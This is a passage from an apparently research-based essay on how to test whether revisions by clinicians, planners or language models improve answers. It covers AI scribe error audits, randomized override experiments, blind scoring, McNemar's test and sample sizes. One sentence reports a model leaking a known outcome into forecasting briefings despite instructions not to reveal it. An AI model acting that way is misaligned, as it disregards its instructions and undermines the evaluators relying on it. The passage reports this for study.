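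Edits that add facts the model didn't have may be the most valuable ones, because those facts resemble Meehl's broken leg, which the formula didn't include. But these edits don't measure how well the model used the information it had, and counting them as corrections would overstate its errors. They also make poor training examples. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on simulated edits of this kind, the models' drafts came closer to clinicians' own summaries but contained more unsupported claims. A model that learns to add test results it hasn't seen will invent them. Filtering out the unsupported additions before training largely prevented this.

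### Errors before and after review

Medical notes also provide some of the few direct counts of errors that survive editing. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 drafts of the notes emergency doctors write when a patient goes home. They found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors edited the draft with the invention, and all but the least experienced removed the invented treatment.

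Five out of six is far better than the one third in Biro and colleagues' simulation, but it concerns a single error, which was easy to spot because the false claim was on the page. As for the omissions, the same six doctors had left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote without a draft. This comparison, which the planted-error simulation lacked, suggests that many of the omissions were either unimportant or ones that doctors would have made anyway.

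Human review can remove a large share of errors when the reviewer has something to check against. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in medical notes, cites work in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly, and the reviewer may be able to replay the recording. A reviewer gets no such clue from a fluent reply that mistakes diabetes for a stomach bug. The paper also notes that omissions are harder to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

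An independent check of the final text can find errors that editors miss, but the number found depends heavily on the checker. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, looked for errors in notes from three deployed AI scribes. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one that survived. The errors included invented patient identities and physical examinations recorded for telephone calls.

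When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction to the checking model, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. With the strict instruction, one of the two models, used alone, flagged 27.8% of the sampled notes, and the other flagged 54.8%. A hospital that used one model to check drafts and the other to check signed notes could therefore see its measured error rate roughly halve or double even if its clinicians changed nothing.

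## Designing a fair test of revisions

Several of the medical trials can't separate the effect of a model's advice from the effect of a second look, because no group of doctors looked twice without advice. Researchers can easily avoid this kind of gap before a test starts, but often can't fix it afterwards. Much the same design works whether a model or a person makes the revisions.

### Before anyone revises

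Everyone in the test has to estimate the same thing. The retailer's planners scored badly partly because they were setting stock levels, while the researchers scored their figures as sales forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely sales first, then adjusting for the costs of having too much or too little stock. Similarly, a test of doctors who review a model's answers should ask for the most likely diagnosis and the recommended action separately. A doctor who changes "no cancer" to "cancer" whenever the chance of cancer is 20% may be right to order scans, but four out of five of those changes will count as errors.

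Researchers should store the model's complete first reply before any revision, because asking again later may produce a different one. Fildes and colleagues could use only company records that held the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales. It also helps to store the model's answer when the reviewer never sees it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that a tool can run silently in those cases, so researchers know what it would have recommended.

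People should record their own answer before they see the model's. Berger and colleagues needed this step to find that people adopt only about a third of the correct advice that contradicts their own answer. But committing to an answer may make people more reluctant to drop it. If staff will normally see the model's answer straight away, the test also needs a group that sees it straight away.

Reviewers should also give a reason for each change when they make it. Three of the four British companies had forecasting software with a place for notes, but planners used it so erratically that they couldn't rely on the notes to explain their past changes. Fildes and colleagues suggest having planners choose a reason from a list, which they expect to discourage small changes based on weak information. If they are right, asking for reasons changes what reviewers do, so the test should require reasons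 from every group.

Researchers can classify a model's revisions by what changed, for example as a corrected calculation, a new format or the completion of an unfinished answer. The model's stated reason for a revision is less useful, because the checks it writes in its reasoning sometimes have little effect on its answer.

### Choosing cases and people at random

Researchers should choose at random which cases a reviewer may revise. If reviewers pick their own cases, as the planners did, the test measures only how well they do on those cases.

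Random choice matters even more when the decision affects what can be observed afterwards. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. If a judge requires an arrested person to deposit money, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court without the deposit. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

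The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw a recommendation from a risk-scoring formula. Because the two sets of hearings were otherwise alike, the researchers could estimate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the recommendation, even though they couldn't measure either rate on its own. The judge's decision differed from the formula's in 30% of hearings without the recommendation and 24.5% with it, but the error rate hardly changed. The formula never made the decision alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done, but that was enough to show that the formula would have made more errors than the judge on two of the three outcomes they examined.

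Researchers can also randomize after a person has proposed a change. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, did this at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where an algorithm sets prices and managers can override them. They blocked a random share of the managers' price changes without telling the managers, so the managers couldn't adapt to the experiment.

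The first experiment covered only the half of the managers' changes that the firm's software rated worst, and blocking them raised profit. In the second, which covered 650,000 products, blocking all changes had no clear effect on profit, but blocking the better-rated half reduced it. The average effect alone would not have shown that the software's ratings partly predicted which changes were good.

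When an answer key exists, researchers can score both versions of every answer, so they do not need to block changes. They still have to decide whether to randomize cases or people. If they randomize cases, the same doctor has the model for some cases and not for others, and habits can carry over between them. A doctor who comes to rely on the model's alerts may look less carefully when the alerts are off, which would lower the scores without the model and make the model seem more helpful than it is.

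Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials dealt with this kind of change in behavior. In the design they propose, some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. Researchers can then measure how people perform when they first get the tool, how their performance changes as they get used to it, and whether people who lose it do worse than those who never had it. A model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't change in this way, so researchers can try several revision prompts on the same stored answer.

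### Scoring without knowing the version

People who judge answers should not know which version they are reading. The best evidence for this is indirect and comes from the forecasting study by Jenkins and Cardei. Briefings from a model that knew the outcome moved forecasts much further toward the truth, even though the model had instructions not to reveal it. So instructions alone may not stop scorers who know which version is revised from favoring it.

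Researchers can hide which answer was revised by shuffling the versions and removing phrases such as "after reviewing my answer". Scorers may still recognize the revised version by its length, so researchers can ask them afterwards to guess which version was which. If they guess right much more than half the time, the scoring wasn't blind.

Automatic scoring is impartial, but its rules can still produce misleading results, as Zhang found by checking the records of two models on the 1,319 GSM8K arithmetic problems. OLMo-3-7B got 533 right both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The prompt asked the model to write KEEP or CHANGE. It wrote KEEP for 869 answers, and the scoring program kept another 432 by default, presumably because the replies contained no usable decision. About a third of the answers therefore stayed the same because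 of the program's default rule, which may have little to do with the model's judgment.

The other model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, with 27 recoveries and 31 harms. But a 1,024-token limit cut off its reasoning in 650 of the first attempts and 546 of the revisions, forcing it to answer immediately. Some recoveries may therefore come from having more room to finish reasoning, and some harms from revisions that were cut off.

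Zhang also scored some revisions in two ways. One applied the model's decision to keep or change its answer, and the other scored whatever new answer the program could find in the reply:

| Model | First answer | Keep-or-change rule | New answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 43.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 47.5% | 48.6% | 26.8% |

Qwen2.5-32B could surely still do arithmetic. The program recorded a failed attempt to change the answer in 664 of its replies, so its score of zero probably comes from the format of the replies. A fair report would state how many answers were unreadable or cut off at each step, and whether the conclusion holds under a different scoring rule.

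### Size, direction and partial changes

For numerical answers, the results should separate large changes from small ones and increases from decreases. The manufacturers' planners gained 3.6 points on average, which hid the harm done by their upward changes. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that preventing half of the upward changes that went in the wrong direction would have improved accuracy by 7 points. For yes-or-no answers, the results should separate changes to "yes" from changes to "no". A doctor may be good at spotting diseases the model missed but bad at dismissing its false alarms, and a single override score would hide this difference.

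When the answers are numbers, the test should also include an arm that keeps only part of each change. This needs no extra reviewers, because researchers can calculate the result afterwards. They should choose the fraction using one set of cases and test it on later ones, because the same fraction can perform differently in a new period. In Fildes and colleagues' earlier data, halving the manufacturers' upward changes gave a mean error of 30.3%, about the same as the software's 30.6%. In the later data, halving gave an error of 38.1%, compared with 32.3% for the software.

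This calculation assumes that reviewers don't know about the rule. Fildes and colleagues warn that forecasters may distort their figures to offset an automatic correction. For example, a planner who knows that the firm will halve every change can double each change before submitting it.

With probabilities, the analysis should also allow for the starting forecast, because one that starts close to the truth has little room to improve.

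### How many answers a test needs

Even a useless revision will change some answers, and by luck the recoveries may outnumber the harms. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, measures how surprising the difference would be if only luck were involved. It uses only the answers whose correctness changed, since the rest contribute nothing to the difference. If revision had no overall effect, each of these changes would be as likely to be a recovery as a harm, like the toss of a coin. With r recoveries and h harms, the test statistic is

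(r − h)² / (r + h)

This statistic exceeds 3.84 by luck alone only about 5% of the time. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, it is (27 − 31)² / 58, or about 0.28, so the model's four-answer loss is no evidence that revision does harm. With 58 changes, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only if the split is at least 37 to 21. Llama-3.1-70B's revisions on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ fixed 122 answers and spoiled 159. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, but the statistic is 4.9, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

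When few answers change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example of 20 problems where a new method fixes eight answers and breaks one. Nine fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 3.9% of the time.

The number of questions a test needs depends on the smallest gain worth detecting and on how many answers change. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for comparing two sets of answers to the same questions. If d is the share of answers whose correctness differs and g is the net gain, it becomes

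N = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size at the 5% level. If 5% of answers change correctness and the net gain is 1 point, N is 7.85 × 0.0499 / 0.0001, or about 3,900 questions. GSM8K's test set has 1,319. With that many, the chance of detecting the gain is only about 37%, and the smallest gain that the test would detect 80% of the time is about 1.7 points. The required number rises quickly when more answers differ:

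| Share of answers whose correctness differs | Questions to detect 1 point | Questions to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 |
| 15% | 11,800 | 2,900 |

Comparing methods on the same questions takes many fewer questions than using separate ones for each method. In Kotawala's data on pairs of models, the calculated number of questions needed was typically about twice as high when the formula ignored that both models answered the same questions.

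The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions. Four gaps were too small to detect reliably, and this rose to six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject. Answers from the same reviewer are probably also alike, so 1,000 answers from ten doctors contain less information than 1,000 answers from a hundred.

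### Where the forecasting analogy breaks

Most of these rules come from, or fit, the research on planners, but some of them don't carry over to language models.

Many revisions, such as changing "Paris" to "Lyon", have no size or direction, so nobody can keep 34% of the change. The number of edited words is a poor substitute for size, as the doctors' edits to drafts showed. Researchers can instead group changes by kind or by how confident the reviewer was. The closest equivalent to a partial adjustment is to count the reviewer's answer as one vote among several.

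A language model can give a different answer each time it runs, and a fresh attempt takes little compute. A vote over fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute as the revision is therefore an essential baseline. Researchers studying planners who revised sales forecasts didn't need this baseline, because running exponential smoothing again on the same sales gives the same forecast.

Finally, a planner's forecast can affect the outcome it is scored against in company records, because a shop can't sell stock it didn't order. Tests with an answer key avoid this problem, since the answer to an arithmetic question is the same whatever the model says. The problem returns once people act on a model's answers, because their actions can change the outcome.

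### A worked plan

Suppose a firm runs a tax helpline and wants to know whether its model's answers become more accurate when the model reviews them or when tax advisers do. It has 3,000 past questions that need short factual answers, and an independent panel has already determined the correct ones. The firm decides in advance that a gain of less than 2 points isn't worth paying for. If up to 15% of answers differ in correctness between the two versions being compared, 3,000 questions are about enough to detect a gain of that size.

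| Arm | Procedure | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | The model answers each question once | Baseline for self-revision |
| Self-revision | The model reviews its stored answer once, without tools or the answer key | The vote |
| Vote | The model makes fresh attempts, using as many tokens as the first answer and the review together | The single attempt |
| Advisers alone | An adviser answers, then looks again without help | The adviser's own first answer |
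| Advisers with the model | An adviser answers, sees the model's answer, then gives a final one | The model's answer that the adviser saw |

The firm first runs a pilot on 300 other questions to estimate roughly how many answers will differ and to find out whether the single attempt, the self-revised answer or the vote is most accurate. The advisers see the most accurate kind of answer in the main test, so the firm compares the advisers with the model at its best.

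The firm randomly assigns 60 advisers to work with the model and 60 to work alone. Each adviser answers 50 questions, so every question goes to one adviser from each group. Advisers in both groups choose a reason from the same short list when they change an answer. Both groups then answer ten extra questions without the model, to test whether working with it made the first group worse at working alone. Scorers mark each answer against the panel's answer without knowing which group it came from.

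For each arm, the firm reports accuracy, cost and the number of unreadable or unfinished answers. It also reports recovery and harm rates for every revision step, and the share of the advisers' overrides that were right. For the advisers who have the model, it compares results on the first 25 questions with those on the last 25, since their reliance on it may change with practice.

Self-revision fails if the whole 95% confidence interval for its lead over the vote lies below 2 points. For example, it would fail if it beat the single attempt by 4 points but the vote by only 0.3, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.5 for its lead over the vote. The firm could then get about the same accuracy from fresh attempts for the same money.

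Overriding fails if the advisers' final answers fall short, in the same way, of the model's answers they saw. If the law requires an adviser to approve every answer, the firm should compare these advisers' final answers with those of the advisers who worked alone. These intervals must allow for each adviser answering 50 questions, which will widen them, so the firm may need to recruit more advisers.

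A revision step succeeds if the interval for its lead lies entirely above zero and extends above 2 points. An interval from −0.5 to 2.5 shows neither success nor failure, so the firm needs to test more questions and shouldn't report that the revisions made no difference.
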